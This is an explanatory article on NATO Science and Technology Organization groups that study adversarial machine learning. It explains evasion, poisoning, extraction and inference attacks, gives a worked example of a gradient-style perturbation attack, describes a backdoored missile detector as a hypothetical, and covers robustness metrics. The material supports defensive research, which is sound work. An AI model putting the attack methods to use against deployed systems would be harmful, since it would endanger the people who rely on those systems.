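# NATO Science and Technology Organization research groups on adversarial machine learning

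## NATO's research organization and the ways machine learning is attacked

The 32 members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and some partner nations carry out defence research through the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO). This research includes adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Engineers train a machine-learning system on examples, such as a hundred thousand labelled photographs, by adjusting the numbers inside a program until its answers match the labels. Armed forces use such programs to find vehicles in aerial footage and to predict when aircraft need maintenance. An opponent who understands how these programs fail can cause them to fail. Several STO teams have studied how opponents do this and what evidence would give a commander good reason to trust a system despite the risk.

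### The organization

The STO's oldest ancestor is the Advisory Group for Aerospace Research and Development (AGARD), which dates from 1952, according to NATO STO's *CPoW 2024* (2024), the public edition of its Collaborative Programme of Work. NATO's leaders decided at the 2010 Lisbon summit to reform the alliance's agencies, and the reform created the present organization by merging the Research and Technology Organization with the NATO Undersea Research Centre, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023).

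A Science and Technology Board governs the STO. Most of its members manage defence research budgets in their own countries, and the NATO Chief Scientist chairs it. The board reports to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body, through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors. Three executive bodies work under the board. The Office of the Chief Scientist in Brussels advises NATO's leadership. The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in La Spezia does research at sea for paying customers. The Collaboration Support Office, in Neuilly-sur-Seine outside Paris, supports the committees of the Collaborative Programme of Work, maintains the network of experts and publishes the reports.

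Research on attacks against machine learning belongs to the Collaborative Programme of Work, which has no central research fund. Each nation pays its own experts, who bring their results, data and laboratory time to a shared problem, so a team can do little beyond what its members' employers will support.

In early 2024, seven scientific and technical committees proposed and oversaw the activities. Six were panels, for vehicles, human factors and medicine, information systems, system analysis, systems concepts, and sensors and electronics, and the seventh was a modelling and simulation group. Every activity carries its committee's letters and a number, as in IST-221. The STO created an eighth committee later that year, for technology and science incubation, and the structure has changed since. NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Executive Officer Kinetic Effects (KIE) 2026* (2026) mentions a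 Kinetic Effects committee that is not in the earlier lists. Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*, a blog post written with an AI assistant, lists nine committees for 2026. The STO's own recruitment notices still give eight, and the STO's figure deserves more weight. Patrick Aufort, a French major general, took over the Collaboration Support Office on 1 July 2026, during this restructuring, as Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO* (2026) reported.

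The programme's size is hard to state because the published figures count different things. On 1 January 2024 there were 343 activities, including work awaiting final publication and national support projects, and NATO STO expected the number to grow as the committees met in spring and autumn. NATO STO's *2024 Highlights* gives more than 400 for the year. The newest official count, about 460, comes from NATO STO's *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air) 2026* (2026), a job advertisement that closed on 7 August. The number of people has changed less. The 2024 programme gives roughly 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts and the 2026 advertisement more than 5,000, though NATO put the figure above 6,000 in 2023. All of these people have national employers, so the figure describes a network rather than a staff.

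### The Information Systems Technology panel

The Information Systems Technology (IST) panel does most of the work on attacks. It covers what NATO calls C5ISR (command and control, communications, computers, cyber, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), meaning the systems that gather information, move it, protect it and present it to commanders. The panel divides its programme into information and knowledge management, architecture and intelligence information systems, and communications and networks. Its declared priorities include artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, so adversarial machine learning, which combines the two, fits well within its remit. Its list of activities starting in 2024 included a task group on defending machine learning against adversarial attacks and another on AI assurance and security. The IST label has so far remained in use through the restructuring,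 and a list from the Turkish Ministry of National Defence includes IST activities that start in 2026 and run as late as 2029.

STO researchers working on artificial intelligence were late to study attacks on it. Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, surveyed the organization's work on artificial intelligence between 2010 and 2021 and sorted it into seven areas, from predictive maintenance to unmanned vehicles. Security against attack is not one of the seven, but it appears among the research challenges listed under advanced algorithms. There the reviewers call for work on training, testing and validation that would make learning tools resilient to input manipulation. They also warn that STO teams have no approved common vocabulary for artificial intelligence, so the same word can mean different things in different reports. The definitions below are the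 usual ones in the wider research field.

### Four families of attack

Attacks differ in when the attacker acts and in what the attacker is after.

- Evasion changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. A crew paints a pattern on the roof of an armoured vehicle, and the detector on a passing drone labels it a civilian lorry.
- Poisoning tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the model learns wrong or hidden behaviour. An opponent plants mislabelled pictures in an open image collection that a defence contractor later uses, and the finished detector ignores any vehicle with a certain mark on its door.
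- Model extraction produces a copy: the attacker feeds a model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a second model on the pairs. An air force flies decoys past an opponent's radar, notes which ones draw a response, and builds its own imitation of the radar's classifier.
- Inference attacks draw information about the training data out of a finished model. An intelligence service gets hold of a vessel-recognition model, finds that it identifies a new submarine with suspicious confidence, and concludes that the model's owners have close-range pictures of the boat.

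Evasion and poisoning attacks make a model's decisions less reliable, while extraction and inference attacks reveal confidential information. In practice, attackers combine these methods. For example, an attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can privately test an evasion attack on it before using the attack on the original.

How much the attacker knows matters as much as the family of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal structure and learned numbers, as an enemy would after recovering a crashed drone with its software intact. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, like someone who sends test messages through a military mail filter to see which ones arrive. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay by a West Point researcher for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, explains why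 keeping a model secret does not make it safe. An input designed to confuse one model can also confuse a different one, a property researchers call transferability. The attacker can therefore train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to design an attack, and try the result on the real target. Transfer is never certain, but it tends to work better the more the two models have in common.

### Why small changes add up

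In an evasion attack, changes too small to notice can reverse a model's answer. A linear classifier, the simplest kind of model, shows how this happens. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score. It gives one answer if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. Suppose the inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a 100-by-100 grey image, each with a value between 0 for black and 1 for white, and a positive score means "armoured vehicle". The weights, some positive and some negative, have a mean absolute size of 0.01, and one photograph scores +1.5.

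Now let an attacker change every pixel by 0.02, which is about five steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. Where the weight is positive the attacker darkens the pixel, and where it is negative the attacker brightens it. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 times the size of that pixel's weight, or 0.0002 on average. That is nothing on its own, but there are 10,000 such changes and all of them push the same way:

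10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0

The score drops from +1.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer reports the vehicle. The attacker made a larger change than necessary, since anything above 0.015 per pixel would have been enough.

The attack works because its changes all push the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength would also move every pixel by 0.02, but about half of the moves would raise the score and half would lower it, so they would nearly cancel. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, the typical net effect of such noise (its standard deviation) is 0.02, a hundred times smaller than the attacker's 2.0. To flip the answer, the noise would have to land 75 standard deviations from its average. The factor of a hundred is the square root of 10,000, because the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the typical effect of noise grows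 only with the square root of that number. With a million pixels the factor would be a thousand, so a higher-resolution camera does not by itself make the classifier safer.

The deep neural networks in real recognition systems are nonlinear, but many behave approximately linearly for small changes around a given image. The attacker can therefore replace the weights with the gradient, a list of how fast the score responds to each pixel. An attacker with white-box access computes the gradient directly, while one with black-box access has to estimate it from repeated queries or borrow it from a substitute model.

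An opponent in the field seldom controls every pixel, but tape or paint can strongly change a small area. By the same calculation, if 200 pixels (2% of the image) each have a weight of 0.01 and change from one end of the scale to the other, the score again shifts by 2.0. Alhajjar cites traffic cases of this kind, in which a few pieces of tape sent an autonomous vehicle into the wrong lane or past a stop sign at speed.

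### Attack, natural failure and assurance

A detector can miss a tank in fog without being attacked. Such natural failures come from conditions that the training data did not cover, such as weather, a worn lens or a new type of vehicle. Alhajjar's list of adversarial attacks blurs the distinction by including game-playing programs that fail badly after a slight change in the rules, which can happen without an attacker. Testers have to separate natural failures from attacks, because resistance to one is little evidence of resistance to the other. The linear classifier above, for example, would pass any test with random noise at a strength of 0.02, but an attacker with the same allowance would beat it at the first attempt.

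The remedies differ too. Training a system on pictures taken in fog helps it cope with fog. Against attackers, Alhajjar recommends adversarial training, in which engineers add altered examples to the training set, such as stop signs with stickers on them. Alhajjar also recommends keeping people in or on the loop to recognise attacks and correct the system. This is sound advice for tape and paint, but much weaker for a change of five grey levels spread over a whole image, which the person watching cannot see.

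Robustness is a system's ability to keep its level of performance when conditions change, as in fog, or when an opponent interferes, for example by painting a pattern on an object. AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that justifies confidence in a system for a stated use. A detector might withstand every known attack and still have no assurance because nobody has tested it and recorded the results. A detector that a painted pattern easily defeats may still have a good assurance case for sorting archive photographs, if no opponent can alter them and an analyst checks the output. Robustness tests supply part of the evidence for assurance. The rest covers matters other than the model's accuracy, such as where the training data came from, who can alter the model, and what the operator does when it is wrong. Because the evidence supports only the stated use, the archive detector's assurance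 case no longer holds if the same model is moved onto a drone.

### Why military use is different

Everything so far also applies to banks and hospitals. Armed forces differ first in the opponents they face. Someone has to deliberately make the images that fool a classifier, and in ordinary life few people do. Alhajjar argues that armed forces cannot count on this, because their systems will operate where the enemy has the time, energy and ability to build such attacks. He adds that commanders most want to send machines where soldiers would be in the most danger, and that these are the places where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. His military examples (an autonomous weapon that takes friendly vehicles for hostile ones, a fighter that a classifier labels a bird) are conjectures, and the demonstrations he cites are civilian, but his argument about motive does not depend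 on them. Only experiments can show how often such an attack would work at range, in bad light and from an unplanned angle.

Data are also scarce. Granak and colleagues report that military applications of autonomy lack annotated ground-truth data, meaning examples with verified labels, and they attribute AI systems' inability to infer context to this shortage. Scarcity also makes poisoning easier, because a hundred planted images are only 0.01% of a collection of a million but 10% of a collection of a thousand. Teams without enough images of their own have good reason to start from public data or a model someone else trained, and an attacker can tamper with either one outside the team's control. Testers are affected too, because they need their own verified examples to measure anything.

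If several nations run the same model, an enemy who captures one copy has white-box access to all of them. A nation that accepts a partner's model may also be unable to inspect the training data, which can be secret, and so has to trust that it was not poisoned. Separate national models would limit the harm from a single capture but not remove it, because attacks can transfer between models, and each nation would have to train on its own smaller stock of data. Allies are still some way from resolving this trade-off. The NATO Association of Canada's *Cyber Security and Emerging Threats*, a commentary on the STO's highlights for 2025, describes data infrastructure and AI-driven autonomy as advancing fast but separately.

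## How the research groups are set up, and which ones study attacks on machine learning

Most STO work on attacks against machine learning happens in research task groups, teams of national experts who spend up to three years on one problem. All the nations on a group's committee must approve the group before it starts, and it then depends on contributions from a few of them.

### From idea to deliverable

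Nations, scientists in the network, committee members and NATO bodies can all suggest a subject. Under the rules in NATO STO's programme for 2024, the idea then goes through these steps:

1. At least four nations declare their support.
2. The supporters draft a technical activity proposal, the document on which the committee decides.
3. The committee takes up the proposal at a business meeting and must endorse it unanimously.
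4. The Science and Technology Board receives it under a silence procedure. Board members have two weeks to object, and if none does, the activity is approved.
5. The team works for up to three years. A task group may include field trials or a joint demonstration of technology.
6. The team delivers its product, usually a technical report.

Committees hold two business meetings a year, each lasting two to five days. In 2024 the IST panel met in Koblenz in late April and in Lillehammer in mid-October, so a proposal that missed the first meeting had to wait almost six months.

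A less mature idea goes first to an exploratory team, a small group that finds out whether the subject deserves a full activity. The committee asks its member nations whether they would commit people and resources, and it can approve the team without the full board. An exploratory team usually lasts one year, according to Granak and colleagues. If the idea proves worthwhile, the team finishes by writing the proposal for a larger activity. The minimum number of nations is less clear. The four-nation rule in the 2024 programme has no exception for exploratory teams, but Trifiletti gives their minimum as two in *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*. Her article appeared on the website of MITRE, an American non-profit research organization that led two such teams, so her figure may reflect what the panel accepted in practice.

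Task groups can run past their three-year limit. Granak and colleagues write that a group lasts three years "unless delayed". The Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG IST-163*, a Belgian record of participation, lists two of the academy's researchers as members of that group, which studied deep learning for cyber defence, for four years, from 6 June 2018 to 6 June 2022. With an exploratory year and the wait for a business meeting, a subject proposed today could easily take five years to reach the end of its task group, not counting the time to publish the report.

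### What the funding and consensus rules lead to

*Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO* (2024), a Czech list of new activities, states that the STO charges nothing for taking part but is not a grant organization and covers costs only in rare cases. The list recommends the activities to doctoral students whose dissertations cover similar topics.

A task group's work therefore consists largely of research that someone in a member's own country has already agreed to fund. Members can gain a lot from this arrangement. If four nations each contribute two person-years, each sees the results of eight. But the group cannot commission research that no member has planned. If it wants aerial pictures of painted vehicles, taken from several heights and in bad light, to test whether an evasion attack works outside the laboratory, it can get them only if a member's employer has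 already planned the flights. Work on public data sets with free software is much easier to contribute, which probably tilts the groups towards digital experiments. Contributing in kind also leaves each nation free to decide what it shares. A working attack on a system already in service would be among the most useful contributions, but it is also what a government has most reason to withhold.

Because approval requires consensus, any nation on the committee can block a proposal, and any board member can block it again, but a nation can agree to a group without contributing to it. In an alliance of 32 members, an approved group may have four nations that contribute and 28 that merely did not object. Approval is therefore weak evidence that NATO as a whole gives the subject priority. The number of contributing nations would be better evidence, but the public programme does not include it.

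Requiring unanimous approval also does little to prevent overlap. If some nations want a group on defences and others want one on assurance, the easiest way to satisfy everyone is to approve both. A veto is most likely to matter for subjects that are politically awkward or involve a nation's secrets. The effect of vetoes is hard to measure because the programme lists only the activities that went ahead.

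### Earlier work in the Chief Scientist's review

In the decade before the task groups of 2024, STO teams mostly encountered attacks on machine learning while working on something else. The main public guide to that decade is the review by Granak and colleagues, which the Office of the Chief Scientist published in August 2022 to share the STO's findings with the rest of NATO. It summarizes completed activities by theme and has an annotated bibliography that includes work still under way. Each activity appears only once, under the theme that fits it best, so a team that studied attacks as part of a sensor project would appear under sensors. The lack of a security theme therefore does not prove that no team studied attacks.

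Several summaries in the review describe poisoning without using the word. Participants in IST-160, a 2017–2018 specialists' meeting on big data and artificial intelligence for military decisions, warned that third parties might inject false or corrupted data, which would affect how much confidence anyone could place in the output. They also concluded that the code had become too large and complex for any formal method of analysis. Participants in IST-178, a 2019–2020 workshop, called detecting corrupted data critical for training neural networks. They considered accepting data only from known repositories but thought this might be too restrictive. Both meetings were discussions among experts, and neither tested how often such corruption would succeed.

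The review also describes how one exploratory team led to a task group. IST-ET-086 spent 2015–2016 on the joint analysis of text, images, video and speech. It recommended collecting and labelling data, and building machine-learning tools that detect events from combinations of these sources. The task group IST-144 took up these suggestions from 2016 to 2020, and its demonstrations included the automatic indexing of moving imagery. It found that large defence data sets produced many false alarms. It also argued that armed forces must prove that a system using machine learning is robust and accountable before they can trust it. The group considered robustness essential to the availability and integrity of any military system, and by accountability it meant a documented explanation of why the system recommends a given action. Granak and colleagues present this argument as the rationale for a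 further task group, IST-169, which was still running when they wrote.

IST-163, the group with the Belgian members, approached the subject from the perspective of computer security. According to the Royal Military Academy's *STO-TR-IST-163 Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense*, its main goal was to pool what NATO nations knew about deep learning in cyber defence and to find the gaps between civilian products and military needs.

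### The exploratory team on threats

In the same year as the review, Tien Pham, a MITRE specialist in AI assurance and a member at large of the IST panel, helped start proposals for two exploratory teams. Trifiletti describes one as being about faster adoption of AI and the other as being about evolving threats to coalition systems that use it. She gives no activity numbers, but the subjects match two entries in the 2024 programme almost word for word, so it is safe to infer that the teams are IST-ET-124, on using an AI maturity model to speed up adoption, and IST-ET-125, "Evolving Threat Landscape for Coalition AI/ML Systems".

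Both teams began work in Paris in March 2023. The year is inferred from their plan to feed findings into NATO's 2023 AI strategy update. More than ten nations and NATO bodies backed the two proposals, but published accounts give only this combined figure, so the number of nations that backed the threat team is unknown. Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville of MITRE led the threat team, and SC Media calls Manville her co-chair.

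In an interview for DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’*, Liaghati said the exploratory team was being built around ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on artificial intelligence. ATLAS breaks an attack into the steps an attacker takes, as MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue does for ordinary computer intrusions. Her example was a fraud in which two people exploited a weakness in the Shanghai tax authority's use of facial recognition and took 77 million dollars over two and a half years. The team was adapting such examples to NATO's uses of artificial intelligence so that members could see which attacks on industry or government systems might also work against their own.

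Experts from governments, armed forces and companies met often by video and at least twice a year in person. The first year was deliberately broad, and the members were to narrow their priorities for the second. An early priority was a safe way to share information about attacks. Executives at large technology companies had told Liaghati that they could not simply call a competitor about a serious flaw, even when it probably affected the competitor too. The team also wanted better defences and red-teaming exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

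All of these accounts rest on what MITRE's own staff said near the start of the work, so they are good evidence of the team's intentions but not of its results. They also show contribution in kind, since MITRE supplied both the team's leaders and its central tool, ATLAS. ATLAS already had a community of more than 80 organizations, which helped the team start quickly. The choice of tool probably also inclined members towards cataloguing and sharing known attacks, as ATLAS does, and away from new experiments.

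### The task groups of 2024

NATO STO listed nine IST task groups due to start in 2024. Four concern artificial intelligence, and one, IST-207, deals with military applications of large language models. The other three appear below with the exploratory team on threats.

| Activity | Known aims | Nations and chair | Dates | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST-ET-125, Evolving Threat Landscape for Coalition AI/ML Systems | Share threat information, improve defences, develop red-teaming | Liaghati and Manville (MITRE, United States); other nations not named | Began March 2023; listed as continuing in 2024 | Well past the usual one-year term; no closing date given |
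| IST-214, Enabling AI Adoption for Enhanced Defense Interoperability | Title only | Not named | Start due in 2024 | Within its three-year limit if it began as planned |
| IST-215, AI Assurance & Security | Title only | Not named | Start due in 2024 | Within its three-year limit if it began as planned |
| IST-221, Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems | Title only | Not named | Start due in 2024 | Within its three-year limit if it began as planned |

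The public edition of the programme gives only a number, a type and a title for each group. The Czech list covers later proposals, and the MITRE interviews took place before the groups existed, so neither gives the missing details. The status of the three task groups therefore has to be calculated from their three-year limit. A group that started on 1 January 2024 would reach the limit at the end of 2026, and one that started in December 2024 would reach it in December 2027, so no final reports are due yet.

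Neither IST-215's nor IST-221's proposal is public, so the difference between their remits must also be inferred from their titles. IST-221 has the narrower subject, since its title covers defences against deliberate attack but not natural failures. IST-215 pairs security with assurance, so its subject should be wider. For a drone's vehicle detector, a group on defences would ask whether adversarial training helps it find vehicles with patterns painted on their roofs, and how much that training reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. A group on assurance would also want that result, along with the origin of the training images, the test records and the instructions to the operator. Both subjects include security, and the titles do not show how the groups divide that work.

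IST-214 is less directly related to attacks on machine learning. If it continues the work of the exploratory team on adoption, its starting point is MITRE's maturity model, a method for judging how ready an organization is to use artificial intelligence. According to Trifiletti, the model's questions cover policies, data, qualified staff and a budget for maintenance. These questions bear indirectly on attacks, because an organization that does not know where its data come from is less likely to notice poisoning.

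### Whether the exploratory team led to a task group

No published account connects IST-ET-125 to either IST-215 or IST-221. In the team's first year, Liaghati told DefenseScoop that she hoped it would grow into a task group, and Trifiletti mentioned that it might if interest lasted.

The circumstantial evidence favours IST-215 as the threat team's successor. Trifiletti describes the team under a heading about securing and assuring AI-enabled systems, and says its broader goal is to move beyond security into assurance, which is close to the title of IST-215. The exploratory teams on adoption and threats are numbered 124 and 125, and the task groups on adoption and assurance are 214 and 215, as one would expect if the panel had converted the pair together. A one-year team that began in March 2023 would also have been ready to hand over in 2024.

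IST-215 is probably the threat team's successor. IST-221 could also be, because the team's aims included better defences, and the team may have led to both groups. But the origin of IST-221 is uncertain. It may have come from other nations with a mature proposal, since the rules allow such proposals to skip the exploratory stage.

Diane Kotras, who led the exploratory team on adoption with Eric Bloedorn, is now one of five guest editors of a special issue on AI security and assurance, according to the NATO S&T Journal. The issue draws on IST-210, a symposium held in October 2025. Her role shows some overlap between the people working on adoption and those working on assurance, but not which task group she or anyone else belongs to. The editors' home institutions, in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, do not indicate the membership of IST-215.

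The STO sometimes states which earlier activity led to a research group. Its 2022 review names the exploratory team behind IST-144, and its 2024 highlights identify IST-223 as the continuation of IST-176, a group on connecting everyday networked devices to military command systems. The STO published both links after the earlier activity had produced results, so it may still publish one for IST-ET-125.

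### Activities from 2025 and 2026

None of the activities on the Czech list, which dates from autumn 2024, has attacks on machine learning in its title. The IST panel's only new task groups on it concern future mobile networks and protected communications. Four other entries, all with planned starts in early 2025, come close to the question of trust:

- SCI-369, a task group of the systems concepts panel, is to establish and speed up trust in complex autonomous and AI systems during development, testing and operations.
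- SAS-SCI-207, a task group of two panels, assesses language-processing software for military use.
- IST-ET-131, an exploratory team, covers the monitoring and control of responsible AI development for military applications.
- IST-HFM-SAS-SET-229, a lecture series of four panels, deals with the alliance's readiness for artificial intelligence.

SAS-SCI-207 is the best documented of them. According to the Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*, the group evaluates large language models and other language software, and wants to build a standard framework for assessing AI technologies in defence. This is in effect assurance work, although the group's title doesn't include the word and the group belongs to panels other than IST. Anyone who searches the STO's programme only for IST numbers or the word "adversarial" will miss it.

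The list gives planned start dates, and its compilers expected exploratory teams from 2024 to return in 2025 in some other format. If IST-ET-131 started on time in March 2025 and kept to one year, its members could have proposed a task group at the panel's spring meeting in 2026, but there is no record of whether they did. The list has only seven task groups for 2026, all from the vehicle panel and none on machine learning security. Proposals made after autumn 2024 could have added others.

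## Measuring how robust a machine-learning model is

No final reports are due yet from the 2024 task groups, but members of an earlier STO group have published a paper on how to measure whether a model will withstand attack. *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* (de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) reviews the available measures and the stages of a model's life at which armed forces would need them. It was written for IST-190, a symposium on artificial intelligence and big data in hybrid military operations, which combine armed force with other means, such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

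The Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which keeps a copy of the paper, lists ten authors. The paper won the best paper award at the symposium, which took place online on 5 and 6 October 2021 and included 34 papers. The symposium's evaluator observed that the paper reviews existing methods and offers no new ones, so its metrics come from the wider research field. A review can still be useful to the STO, because without a common vocabulary, two laboratories that both report a "robustness of 80%" may have measured different things.

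### The task group behind the paper

The paper almost certainly came from research task group (RTG) IST-169. Its abstract in the Dutch record is a task group's mandate, which describes what "this RTG" will look into but doesn't give the group's number. The abstract ends with an argument about robustness and accountability that Granak and colleagues give, in nearly the same words, as the rationale for IST-169. They also expected IST-169 to study how algorithms can be understood and how they can exploit context in human scenarios, which fits less well because it sounds more like research on explanation. The shared wording is stronger evidence than this mismatch.

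The mandate in the Dutch record covers more than measurement. Its main example is a missile-detection system that someone has trained to report nothing when it sees one type of missile. The buyer cannot find the manipulation because the model is too large and complex to inspect. The group was to study how an opponent could carry out such training, how engineers could train systems that avoid the problem, and what documentation would protect a customer. It was also to examine fake sensor data during operations, and ways to record a decision so that someone could later check whether it was correct given the information available at the time. A robustness metric helps with some of these tasks, but the missile example and the formulas below show its limits.

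### What a metric is for

De Marchi and colleagues took their definition of robustness from a committee draft of ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for artificial intelligence. The standard, published in 2022, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. Nobody can test a model under every circumstance, so a usable metric measures how much performance remains under one stated condition. De Marchi and colleagues name six such conditions, including adversarial action, so a model needs several robustness scores.

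They see four uses for metrics over the life of a model: development, model selection, security risk assessment and deployment. Each use has different requirements. During development, engineers may compare dozens of versions a week, so they need a metric that is quick to compute, even if it is rough.

Model selection calls for a trade-off. Suppose model A gets 95% of ordinary images right and 40% of attacked ones, while model B gets 90% and 70%. If a share q of the images is under attack, the two models do equally well when

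0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.90 × (1 − q) + 0.70 × q

This gives q = 1/7, or about 14%. Model A makes fewer mistakes when the share of attacked images is below that threshold, and model B does when it is above. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which suits a photograph archive better than a battlefield, where an opponent will save the attack for when it matters. A commander might reasonably choose model B even when expecting attacks on only 1% of images.

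A robustness score is one input among several in a security risk assessment. A model that fails under an attack requiring full knowledge of its weights is a small risk in a guarded data centre and a larger one on a drone that may crash behind enemy lines. After deployment, nobody knows the correct answers for new images as they arrive, so operators have to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden rise in the share of images on which the model has low confidence.

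### Conditions without an opponent

Testers can measure how robust a model is to conditions that arise without an attack. The measures below are common in the wider research field, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | Common measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, blur or sensor noise | Accuracy under the disturbance, divided by accuracy without it | A fall from 0.92 to 0.74 means the model keeps 80% of its performance |
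| A new region, season or camera | Accuracy on verified examples from the new setting, compared with the old one | 0.92 in summer and 0.66 in snow |
| Objects absent from the training data | The chance that the model is more confident about a random familiar object than about a random unfamiliar one | 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation |
| Misplaced confidence | The gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers | Answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.20 |

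All four are averages over conditions that arise independently of the model, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Measuring adversarial robustness therefore involves searching for that case, and the result depends on how good the search is.

### The smallest change that works

The most basic of these measures is the minimum adversarial perturbation, the smallest change to an input that makes the model change its answer. If f(x) is the model's answer for an image x, and δ is the list of changes to its pixels, then

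ρ(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The bars stand for a norm, a rule for expressing the list's size as one number. Three norms are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same model. For example, the linear classifier from the first section took 10,000 pixels as input and gave a score of +1.5. If all its weights are the same size, each is 0.01.

- The largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm): the attacker needs just over 1.5 ÷ (10,000 × 0.01) = 0.015, about four grey levels.
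- The straight-line distance between the two images (the L2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: the attacker needs just over 1.5. A change of 0.015 to each of 10,000 pixels has exactly this length, because 0.015 × √10,000 = 1.5.
- The number of pixels changed (often called L0): the attacker needs 151, if each can move from one end of the scale to the other.

A report that a model "withstands perturbations up to 0.01" is meaningless unless it also gives the norm and the scale of the pixel values. A perturbation of 0.01 is 255 times smaller if the pixels run from 0 to 255 than if they run from 0 to 1.

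For a linear model, a short division gives the smallest input change that alters the model's answer. For a deep network, finding this minimum exactly usually takes too much computation, so testers look for upper and lower limits instead. Any successful attack gives an upper limit, because the minimum cannot be larger than a change that has already worked. A mathematical proof that no change below some size can alter the answer gives a lower limit. If an attack succeeds at 0.8 and a proof covers everything up to 0.3, the minimum lies between them, and narrowing that range requires either a successful attack with a smaller change or a proof that covers larger changes.

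### Robust accuracy

A buyer wants to know about a whole set of images as well as about single ones. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attacks of a stated strength. For n images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ and a strength limit ε (epsilon), the formula is

RA(ε) = (number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) ÷ n

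An image counts toward robust accuracy only if no permitted change to it defeats the model, but a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the permitted changes. Suppose a detector gets 920 of 1,000 images right before any attack, and the tester's attack then defeats it on 310 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 610 ÷ 1,000 = 0.61, but this is only an upper limit, because a better attack might defeat the detector on some of the remaining 610. If a proof shows that no permitted change defeats the detector on 480 of the images, the true figure lies between 0.48 and 0.61.

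Some laboratories report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, usually as a share of the images that the model got right before the attack. In this example, the attack succeeded on 310 of those 920 images, or 34%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 66%, which overstates the robust accuracy by five points.

Testing with weak attacks overstates a model's robustness. An attack that takes one large step along the gradient needs little computation, but in this example it might defeat the detector on only 180 images, for a robust accuracy of 0.74. An attack that takes fifty small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one would find more failures. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the weakness, for instance by rounding the input so that a tiny change has no effect on the score. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, although images that fool the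 model still exist and an attacker could find them with a substitute model.

Three checks can expose an inflated score:

- An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one who can only submit inputs. If the black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack is not working properly.
- With no limit on the size of the change, any attack should eventually bring accuracy down to about zero, since the attacker could replace the whole image.
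- If success keeps rising with more steps or more random starting points, the tester stopped too early.

When an attack is repeated from several random starting points, an image should count as a failure if any run fools the model, because a real attacker needs to succeed only once on each image. For example, five runs might leave robust accuracies of 0.62, 0.61, 0.63, 0.60 and 0.64, but a combined robust accuracy of 0.57. Reporting the average, 0.62, would overstate the model's robustness.

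Small test sets add sampling error. With 1,000 images, a measured accuracy of 0.61 has a 95% margin of about plus or minus three percentage points. With 100 images, a more realistic number for a rare military vehicle, the margin is almost ten points. Two models measured at 0.61 and 0.68 on such a set could easily be equally good. The margin accounts only for the random selection of test images, so it cannot correct for an attack that was too weak.

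### Certified radius

A certified radius is a proved lower limit on how far an image must be changed, in any way, before the model's answer can change. Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain it, and it works even for large networks because it uses only the model's outputs. The method adds different random noise to many copies of the image, has the model classify each one, and takes the most frequent answer.

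The proof relies on how little a small shift can do to a cloud of random copies. The noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma), and the most frequent answer has probability p. If the attacker moves the image a distance r, measured as a straight line, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r too. The old and new clouds overlap heavily when r is small compared with σ, so most copies still get the same answer. In the worst case the probability falls from p to

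Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r ÷ σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, turning a share back into a number of standard deviations. The answer cannot change while this probability stays above one half. Since Φ(0) is exactly one half, the safe distance is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With noise of 0.25 and a top-class probability of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. At half that distance the worst-case probability is about 0.74, and at the full distance it falls to 0.5, where the guarantee ends.

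The top-class probability, p, has to be estimated from samples. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, a careful tester uses a lower estimate of about 0.87, at 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to 0.28. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the lower estimate is only 0.993 and the radius can't exceed about 0.62. More samples raise this limit slowly, while stronger noise raises it quickly but makes the images harder to recognise. If doubling the noise to 0.5 cuts p from 0.90 to 0.74, the radius stays at 0.32. At five milliseconds per copy, processing 1,000 copies one after another takes five seconds, which is fine for archive photographs but far too slow for a missile warning.

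A radius of 0.32 is also small. If the change is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, each pixel can change by only 0.0032, which is less than one grey level. The attack on the linear classifier changed every pixel by 0.02, a straight-line distance of 2.0, which is more than six times the radius.

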